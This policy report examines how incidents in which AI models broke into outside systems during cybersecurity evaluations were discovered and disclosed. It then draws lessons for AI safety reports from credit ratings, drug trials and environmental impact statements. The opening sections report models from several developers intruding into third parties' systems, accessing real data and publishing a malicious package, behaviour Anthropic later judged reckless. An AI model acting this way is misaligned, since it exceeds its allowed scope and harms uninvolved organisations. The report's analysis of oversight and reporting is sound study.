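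Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI's models compromised parts of those systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had been responsible. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but didn't know which model had taken them. It thought the attacker might be a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted downloadable one. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model that was never meant to leave OpenAI.

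The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert that led to its own discovery came on 19 July and concerned odd activity inside its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and that match helped connect the two investigations.

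OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the same type of evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop the run. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity in its own systems, and the post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its side, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI noticed first.

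In most of the other cases, the developer or its testing contractor found the intrusion before the victim did.

| Organisation entered | When | Who found it first | When the organisation heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Learned the source on 20 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September |
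| Three organisations, by Claude models | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July |
| Target of an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August | By September |
| Three companies, by Google's Gemini | May | The contractor told developers in late July | Google has since contacted them |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three intrusions. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, although in the most serious case Claude had accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

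These cases suggest that outsiders don't always see damage better than the developer does. A test transcript records each action the model takes, so the developer has a fuller account of the intrusion than most victims will ever have. But transcripts help only if somebody reads them, and Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, which followed Hugging Face's. Anthropic then told Irregular, the contractor that had built the exercises. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular warned the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed its cases publicly in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

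Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts that contained the January intrusion. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. When METR reviewed Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it drew some confidence from the absence of major incidents in weeks of public use. Nobody knew then that an early version of the model had already broken into outside systems. The intrusion happened in a test without the public product's safeguards, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but readers should take less reassurance from a lack of known incidents.

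A developer can also misjudge an incident it has found. In July Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

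The Australian case shows how slowly news can reach a victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, and emailed the responsible agency 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public and sat unread for almost 36 hours. By the time anyone read it, 12 weeks had passed since the intrusion. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

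### Who must report, and when

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but their thresholds are high. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and harm from one of the Act's catastrophic risks. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would probably not have counted under either category. The Act also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk, and it is less clear whether the intrusion would have counted under that category.

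The EU's Code of Practice covers more. Signatories should send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A 15-day limit running from 12 August would have expired two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. It would not have applied during the eight weeks before 12 August, when OpenAI had the record but had not found it.

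Australia intends to legislate in early 2027. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers will have to notify the government quickly of significant incidents, but that the government has not settled the thresholds. In the United States, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models in a letter about Meta's incident.

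A duty on developers can't bring in cases that developers never see. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a channel through which members of the public can report critical incidents. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a more ambitious proposal, from a paper with 34 authors, for reports from independent researchers and users. It has three main parts:

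- **A standard flaw report.** The reporter identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For a bad output, the report should also say how often it appears in response to relevant prompts.
- **Legal protection.** Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules of engagement. Terms of service that ban reverse engineering or automated data collection can otherwise deter them.
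- **A coordination centre.** It would pass each report to every company affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others and researchers may tell only one developer.

Longpre and Appel also want developers to offer bounties for flaws and a proper reporting interface, because many provide only an email address. The Medicare case suggests that government agencies need a reporting interface too.

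The main objection is that voluntary reports are a poor basis for counting anything. People report what they notice and care about, and publicity can raise the count without any change in the harm, as drug regulators know from reports of side effects. The same incident can also be entered more than once. In August 2026 Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, has two entries dated 6 August that apparently describe this case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered the other company's systems.

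Mandatory reports can also mislead. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the American clearing house for child abuse material had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon. Amazon had found the suspected material in data collected to train its models, so treating the total as a count of AI-made images would be badly wrong.

This objection is strong against using reports to measure how common a harm is, but much weaker against using them to find flaws. If a researcher explains how to reproduce a flaw, the developer and other testers can confirm it themselves, even if the researcher is unrepresentative. They also don't need to link the report to a particular victim.

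Tracing a harm to a model is harder, but Hugging Face and OpenAI did it within a day of comparing credentials. A law could require developers to search their logs when a bank, hospital or police force sends them evidence of a serious case, and to say whether their model was involved. Their answers would also supply some of the matches that the two-list estimate needs. But a developer would have no logs to search if the offender had used a downloaded model.

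## What credit ratings and drug trials show about evidence the seller pays for

A developer that searches its own logs for harm has some reason to hope it finds none. Credit ratings and drug trials have a similar problem, because the seller usually pays for the evidence about what it sells. In both fields, outsiders can compare that evidence with other records or with what happened later, so researchers have measured how much the seller's money changes the results and which remedies help.

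### Shopping for a rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. AAA is the best grade, and BBB is the lowest that counts as investment grade. The big American agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Since the 1970s, the company or bank selling the bond (the issuer) has usually paid for the rating instead, an arrangement known as issuer pays.

An issuer can get a flattering rating even if every agency is honest. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency posts its fee, studies the investment and proposes a rating, which is right more often than not. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. If it doesn't like the rating, it can try another agency. Sophisticated investors may infer something from a missing rating, but trusting investors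 take published ratings at face value.

Suppose each agency is right 80% of the time. A bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency, a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two, and a 49% chance from three. If the issuer gets three ratings and publishes only the good ones, investors who trust them will buy nearly half of the bad investments, believing they are good.

The same selection biases a rating on a numerical scale. Suppose three agencies make unbiased, independent and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one notch, the smallest step on the scale. The expected value of the highest error is 3 / (2√π), or about 0.85 of a notch, which is the average gain for an issuer that publishes only the best of the three ratings. With two agencies the gain is 0.56, and with ten it is 1.54. The gain is smaller if the agencies make some of the same mistakes.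 With three agencies, it falls to about 0.6 if half of the variance in their errors is shared.

The selection misleads readers because they don't know how many ratings the issuer saw. If they knew the issuer had approached three agencies, they could subtract the 0.85. It would be better still for the issuer to publish all three ratings, because their average would have no bias and a standard deviation of only 0.58.

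Bolton and colleagues find that two competing rating agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, because a second rating adds information but also gives the issuer another chance to shop for a favourable one. An AI developer that commissioned several safety reviews and published only the most favourable would have the same advantage, and training more reviewers would increase it by giving the developer more to choose from. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and disclosure of any financial ties between companies and auditors.

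### When S&P began charging issuers

Moody's started charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In between, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P started charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

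S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The rise lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern is the best evidence that payment caused the change, because a general improvement in the economy would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

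*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same events. An agency under contract to an issuer can get private information from it, so some of the agency's higher ratings may have been correct. In the study, more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits. Issuer-paid agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting default after the switch, relative to investor-paid agencies.

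Both accounts could be partly right, because the companies paying the largest fees may also have had the most information to share. METR made a similar trade when it accepted a possible veto in return for access to Anthropic's private documents.

### Adjusting the model's answer

Corporate bonds are fairly simple to rate, and issuers' payments had only a modest effect on their ratings in the 1970s. The agencies' worst failures came three decades later with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds, often backed by mortgages, and sells claims on the income in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even though the pooled assets are risky. The bank arranging the deal wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on it.

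Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used one major rating agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared how much of each deal the agency approved as AAA with how much its own model supported. On average, the approved amount exceeded the model's by 12.1% of the deal, so a $500 million CDO would have about $60 million more AAA debt than the model supported. The agency's adjustments were upward in 84% of cases where it made one.

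The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the deals that looked worst. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, 42.6% of the deal qualified for AAA, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustment was almost zero.

Griffin and Tang found that deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades later, a result they repeated in the version they published in 2012. An adjustment isn't necessarily a favour to the client, because analysts may know something that a model leaves out, such as the skill of the manager choosing the loans. But if the analysts had been using good information, the adjusted deals should have held up better than the model predicted. Griffin and Tang also found that neither managers' experience nor features such as insurance explained the adjustments.

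The agency also departed from its published standards. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches in deals that closed before April 2007 met its AAA limit on the chance of default, and more than 90% met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

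When staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, searched more than two million of the agencies' emails, they found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Comparing the rating model's output with the final rating was much more informative. AI developers could allow the same comparison by keeping the raw result of every test and a record of each change made before publication. For example, METR could question Anthropic's staff survey because the system card included both the original and the changed answers.

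The shopping example assumes that the agencies are honest, and later work suggests that this is too generous. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) distinguishes shopping, in which agencies keep to their standards and the issuer picks among them, from catering, in which an agency relaxes its standards to win the business. CDO tranches with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating, even though investors had paid a premium for the second. If issuers had only been shopping, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because they would have met the standards of two honest agencies.

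In 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' inputs, Moody's and S&P's private estimates of the chance of default differed by 30.3% on average. Yet for tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% of the capital got AAA from both. When Moody's assumptions supported a larger AAA tranche, S&P tended to increase the amount it would rate AAA, and Moody's did the same to a lesser degree when S&P's assumptions supported a larger one. The banker could tell each agency the other's view. Two matching reports on an AI model would be similarly weak confirmation if the developer had shown the first report to the second assessor.

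### When reputation disciplines the agency

Rating agencies have long argued that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped believing them. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, tested this on about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If the agencies had delayed downgrades to please valuable clients, bond investors should have anticipated more of those downgrades. They concluded that the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations outweighed their incentive to please clients.

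Their data predate the peak of the CDO boom, when the incentives were different. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, model an agency that first builds a reputation by reporting accurately and then exploits it by selling inflated ratings. According to Bolton and colleagues, the agency in that model has less incentive to tell the truth when more of its business comes from complex products.

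Part of the reason is that an agency is less likely to be caught inflating ratings in a boom, when few borrowers default. Suppose that inflating a rating brings an agency $2 million in extra business and that getting caught would cost it $20 million. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, the expected cost is $4 million and the agency does better by rating honestly. If a boom lowers the chance to one in 20, the expected cost is $1 million and the agency does better by inflating. Bolton and colleagues also find more inflation when many investors are trusting and when the issuer is a large or frequent customer. These conditions coincided before the crisis. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006, and a dozen banks arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in a sample examined by the SEC.

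An investor choosing between two deals could still learn something from ratings in that period. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends the issuer-pays model, points out that even among mortgage-backed securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower ones. But a bank deciding how much capital to set aside needed to know how risky AAA debt was, and it couldn't learn that from the ranking. A system card could fail in the same way, by correctly reporting that a new model is safer than the last one while understating the danger of both.

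### What reform changed

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made rating agencies more liable for their ratings (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia 2014, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*). The SEC examines the registered agencies every year and must publish a summary of its findings. The summary must cover, among other things, the agencies' responses to material deficiencies and whether they have acted on earlier recommendations (SEC 2025).

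Issuers still pay for ratings, however. Congress considered having an independent board, rather than the issuer, choose the agency for each complex deal, but settled for a study. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page lists the study with a date of December 2012, and no assignment system followed.

Greater liability did not clearly make ratings better. Dimitrov and colleagues found that after the Act, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative to investors. An agency that fears lawsuits can protect itself by giving every issuer a lower rating. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, however, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam measured how strongly market prices responded to rating changes and found that ratings became more informative after the Act,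 except for highly complex assets. That exception matters because the failures of 2007 and 2008 were in complex products.

Bolton and colleagues modeled a narrower reform, a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main rating agencies. It required issuers to pay upfront, whatever the rating was. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still pay for three ratings and hide two. Preventing that requires automatic disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. An agency that has already been paid may also work less carefully, so somebody needs to check its methods. METR wasn't paid for its work on Mythos 5.2, but it still needed Anthropic's goodwill to get information.

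### Letting the buyer pay

Returning to ratings that investors pay for may not remove bias, because investors can also want a particular answer. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants acting as raters leaned towards whatever suited the position their client held. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who might notice it.

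American life insurers are a much larger example. Regulators require them to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, so an insurer that buys a risky bond benefits if the rating is too high. Insurers increasingly use private letter ratings, which the rating agency discloses only to whoever pays for them. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025, and that the insurers facing the largest increases in required capital turned to private ratings most.

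Drexler and Polacek compared default rates from 2020 to 2025 for privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grades. The private ratings were too high by the equivalent of one notch overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds. Investors recognized some of the extra risk, since insurers received an extra 1.26 percentage points of interest on privately rated bonds. Part of that premium compensated insurers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so treating all of it as hidden default risk would overstate how inflated the ratings were.

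Professors at Columbia reached a similar conclusion. According to Institutional Investor, they found that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, even though the privately rated bonds were twice as likely to become impaired. *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing*, a reply from the rating agency KBRA, questions how the professors interpreted their evidence.

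A hospital that has already bought an AI model might similarly prefer a reassuring assessment, especially if an unfavorable one would force it to replace the model. The insurers' regulators have responded by adding a check on the ratings rather than changing who pays for them again. Since January 2026, they have been able to contest a rating they consider unreasonable, partly by comparing the bond's yield with the yields of similar bonds.

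### Antidepressant trials with two sets of records

Drug companies pay for most of the trials used to decide whether their products reach the market. In the United States, they must file their plans and data with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including data from trials that fail. They have much more freedom over what they send to medical journals. A doctor who reads only the journals may therefore judge a drug more favorably than the FDA did.

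Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and his colleagues measured this difference in 2008. They found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the agency's files, covering 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as a success despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
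| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked successful. The FDA considered only 38 (51%) of all 74 trials, published or not, successful. The drugs still worked better than placebo in the FDA's data, but the average benefit looked 32% larger in the journals. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them, but readers got the same distorted picture in either case.

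This is a form of rating shopping in which the company chooses among trials instead of agencies. The 11 trials that were presented as successes are more like the CDO adjustments. Many emphasised a result other than the one the researchers had planned to treat as most important.

In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals published all 15. Of the other 15, seven were published with their disappointing results plainly stated, and eight were unpublished or misdescribed. In the earlier group, three of 36 unsuccessful trials had been reported plainly. Journals also exaggerated the average benefit by roughly half as much as before.

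A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined earlier research on drug and device studies across many kinds of treatment. It found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. Some of this gap could have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to spend their money testing products that are likely to work.

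The reviewers could not explain the gap with the usual checks on trial quality. Industry studies did about as well as other studies on those checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. A well-run trial can still make a drug look better than it is by comparing it with a placebo instead of the best alternative, or with a rival drug at too low a dose. An auditor who only confirms that an AI developer ran its chosen tests properly would miss the same problem. OpenAI's trial with MIT, for instance, had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

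### Registration and raw data

The main remedy for missing trials is to announce them in advance. A company registers a trial in a public database before enrolling patients, stating what it will measure and which outcome matters most. Anyone can then check whether the trial was published and whether its main outcome changed. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005. A 2007 US law also requires sponsors of many trials to post their results, normally within a year of completion.

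In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published evidence for registration from 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their plans. Other things had changed too, including standard care, which had improved and made it harder for a new treatment to do better. Still, some of the earlier researchers had probably found a benefit by choosing what to emphasise after seeing the data.

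Many trial sponsors have not complied with these rules. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials that should have posted results under the US law. Only 41% had posted them on time, and only 64% had posted them at all. Companies complied more often than universities did. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any. Journals have also been lax. A team led by Ben Goldacre compared reports of 67 trials in five leading journals with the trials' registered or written plans, and found that 58 omitted planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosing the change.

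Developers could register safety tests in much the same way. Before testing a new model, a company would publish the list of tests, the number of runs and the result that would trigger stronger safeguards. That would answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody knew how high the score in Anthropic's biology exercise had to be to change the company's decision. Developers run too many informal tests during training to register them all, but the tests they use to justify a release are few enough to list.

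Registration reveals missing results but not mistakes in the analysis, so the FDA also takes companies' raw data and runs its own calculations. Reanalysis can reverse a trial's published conclusions. A 2001 journal article on a trial in teenagers called the antidepressant paroxetine generally well tolerated and effective. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the company's data and found that paroxetine had worked no better than placebo and had increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Doctors could read and cite the original article for 14 years before a journal published the reanalysis.

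### Harms too rare for a trial

Even an honest and fully reported trial will miss rare harms. Suppose a harm affects a fraction p of patients. The chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with seeing none, statisticians usually set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of that harm is one in 500. International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should have taken a drug for a long-term, non-life-threatening condition before approval, but only 100 of them for a year. For a harm that takes a year to appear, 100 patients without a case leave an upper limit of 3%.

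If a developer runs 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. In a billion similar conversations, that rate would produce 300,000 failures. It is only an upper limit, so the real number could also be zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the developer made its 10,000 tests by rewording 100 scenarios, they might be little more informative than 100 independent tests, and the limit would then be about 3%. Usage logs offer much larger samples. Anthropic found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have had about a 46% chance of including no such conversation.

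Some harms go unnoticed because they are common. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) reached the American market in 1999. A trial published the following year found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with an older painkiller, naproxen, and Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. In a later trial, 46 of 1,287 people taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after millions of people had used it. Individual doctors could hardly have spotted the added risk, because older patients often have heart attacks anyway.

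Regulators therefore continue to monitor drugs after approving them. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By 2017, 71 of them (32%) had a safety problem serious enough to prompt a withdrawal, a new warning of the strongest kind, or a public safety notice. Only three were withdrawn. For half of the affected drugs, the first of these actions came more than 4.2 years after approval.

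Much of this surveillance still depends on doctors and patients reporting suspected side effects. A 2006 review of 37 studies estimated that 94% of side effects typically go unreported. The FDA has since added Sentinel, which searches insurance and medical records covering many millions of people. It can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't, so it can also find an increase in a common illness.

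Usage logs give AI developers an advantage over drug companies, which don't know who took their drugs on a given day. A version of Sentinel for chatbots would have to link those logs to medical records, with patients' consent or strong privacy protections, and an independent body would have to run the comparison.

### What default and death certificates provide

These remedies depend on a later fact that can be compared with the original claim. A bond has a repayment date, and a borrower that misses it has defaulted, whatever rating the agency gave. Griffin and Tang could tell bad adjustments from good ones because the CDOs eventually did badly. Some of the severe risks in a system card can be checked in a similar way. If a developer says its model can't break into well-protected systems and the model then does so, the claim was wrong.

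Nothing comparable happens with dependence or market power. A hospital can rely on a model for ten years without an outage, and nobody will know whether it could have managed without one. A customer who pays $40 for a model can't later discover that the competitive price would have been $30, because the competitive market never existed. A developer that understated either risk would be unlikely to be caught, so concern for its reputation would restrain it even less than it restrained the rating agencies.

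Drug trials also work because everyone agrees beforehand on what to measure, such as survival after a year or a score on a standard depression scale. Developers have no such agreed measure of unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. Drug trials can also randomly assign half of their patients to a placebo, but nobody can create a similar control group to measure how a dominant AI supplier affects an economy.

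A drug also stays the same after approval, so evidence about it accumulates. A paroxetine tablet sold today contains the same active molecule as one sold in the 1990s. But results for one AI model may not apply to its successor, or even to the same model after an update.

Drug regulators have power that AI assessors mostly lack. The FDA gets raw data because a company can't sell a new drug without its approval. By contrast, METR's 2026 review of Opus 4.6 came out after customers had been using the model for weeks. A system card also has a greater conflict of interest than an issuer-paid credit rating in one respect, because the seller writes it as well as paying for it.

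A government could create some of the missing outcomes for dependence by defining them in advance. A health ministry could record how many scheduled appointments each hospital completes during a planned day without its AI model, and how accurately its doctors read scans that day. A developer could register a forecast beforehand, and the ministry could publish how far off it was. For market power, the closest equivalent is to track how prices change when a rival enters or leaves the market, which requires records from the competing companies.

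## What environmental impact statements show about forecasting effects beyond the project

Governments already require forecasts like these for railways, dams and mines. An environmental impact statement predicts a project's effects on its surroundings before construction begins. US federal agencies have prepared such statements since 1970 under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and many other countries have adopted some version of the idea. The statements cover effects further beyond the project than most system cards do beyond the model, and researchers have compared some of the forecasts with what happened.

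### Who writes a statement and who can challenge it

NEPA requires an environmental impact statement when a federal agency plans to build, fund or approve something likely to affect the environment significantly. The Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the statement to cover the project's reasonably foreseeable effects, including any unavoidable harm. The statement must also compare a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency must consult other agencies with relevant powers or expertise and publish their comments with the statement.

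The agency is responsible for the statement even when a private company proposes the project. Agencies have often relied on consultants paid by the company. A 2023 amendment requires agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare the statement itself under agency supervision. According to the U.S. Code, the agency must still evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. The amendment also limits most statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices, and normally gives the agency two years to finish. Under a newer provision, *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews*, a sponsor can get a set completion date by paying a fee towards preparing or supervising the statement.

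A sponsor that writes its own impact statement has a reason to slant it, much as a bond issuer has a reason to shop for a favorable rating, so the statement's reliability depends heavily on how closely the agency reviews it. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) kept the rules on documents prepared by applicants and contractors binding, but moved most of the department's other procedures into a handbook that it can change more quickly.

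When an agency announces that it will prepare a statement, it must invite the public to comment on the likely effects and the alternatives, and to send in relevant studies. Opponents can later sue, and a court can set aside an approval that the agency has not reasonably explained. The court won't judge whether the project is a good idea, because NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project as long as it has considered the harm.

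### How often the forecasts came true

In 1987 Paul Culhane published a comparison of 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements with the effects that followed. Only 30% of the effects were clearly close to their forecasts. Almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. A forecast of "some increase in noise", for example, is correct whether the increase is slight or severe. Relatively few forecasts were wrong, and Culhane found even fewer unanticipated effects. The statements seem to have been more reliable for identifying effects than for estimating their size, although poor records may have hidden some unanticipated effects.

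*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), a British study, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects using site visits, interviews and documents. It reported that only 488 of them (56%) could be tested, and that 383 of those were accurate or nearly so. That is 79% of the testable predictions but only 44% of all 865. The overall accuracy rate could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if every untestable prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right.

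Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian statements was less encouraging. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that it covered 181 statements. Buckley found that predictions specific enough to test were 44% accurate on average. They were less accurate where the damage was worse than expected.

These audits are old, and there are few newer ones. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined the reasoning in statements from seven countries rather than the outcomes. It found that the statements classed few effects as significant and often called measures to reduce harm effective without clear justification. Audits are scarce partly because agencies have little reason to return to a finished project. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, Ahammed's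 2007 thesis on Australian practice, ranked monitoring and auditing among the weakest parts of the process worldwide. Auditors can study only projects that somebody monitored, and those may well have been the better-run ones.

A developer's forecasts about society would probably be less accurate than the record of environmental impact statements suggests. Engineers have decades of measurements of how noise travels from a road, but nobody has comparable data on how a profession loses a skill. Vagueness is easier to fix than inaccuracy. In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI sensibly warned about growing overreliance, but the warning was too vague for an auditor to ever mark wrong. An auditor could check a forecast of how many appointments hospitals would complete on a planned day without the model, even if the number was little better than a guess.

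### Many small effects

Impact statements can all be accurate and still miss serious damage from the projects combined. Suppose the fish in a river will die if it loses more than 20% of its summer flow, and 30 farms each apply to take 1%. Each farm correctly reports a minor effect. If the agency approves all 30, the river loses 30% of its flow and the fish die. In the same way, hospitals that each sensibly adopt the same AI system can create a shared weakness.

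For decades, NEPA practice addressed this by requiring each statement to cover cumulative effects, meaning the project's effects combined with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects. In the river example, the 21st farm's statement would have to report that the limit was about to be crossed. This is an improvement, but the water still goes to whoever applied first. Whoever writes a statement also has to know about everyone else's plans, and Singh and colleagues found that few statements seriously considered how cumulative effects interact.

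The requirement has weakened. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, made final in January 2026, withdrew the government-wide rules that had contained it. A month later, the Department of the Interior stopped requiring separate analysis of direct, indirect and cumulative effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. Goldberg Segalla's *Department of Interior Overhauls NEPA Regulations* explains that the department regards these categories as artificial distinctions that the statute doesn't contain. That reading is fair, since the statute mentions only reasonably foreseeable effects. An agency can still choose to add up the farms' withdrawals.

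The usual remedy is to assess the whole programme or region first. An agency would study the river once, set the limit at 20%, and decide how to divide it, for instance by allowing each of the 30 farms two thirds of 1%. Under NEPA, later statements can rely on that study for five years without the agency reviewing it again, unless important new circumstances or information emerge. After that, the agency has to confirm that the analysis still holds.

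Evidence that programme-level statements work comes mostly from single cases. In 2012 the Department of the Interior finished one for solar power in six southwestern states and marked out 17 zones for development. It later reported that it had reviewed three projects in a Nevada zone in under ten months, less than half the time earlier projects took. So the approach can save time, but the review times don't show whether the desert was better off.

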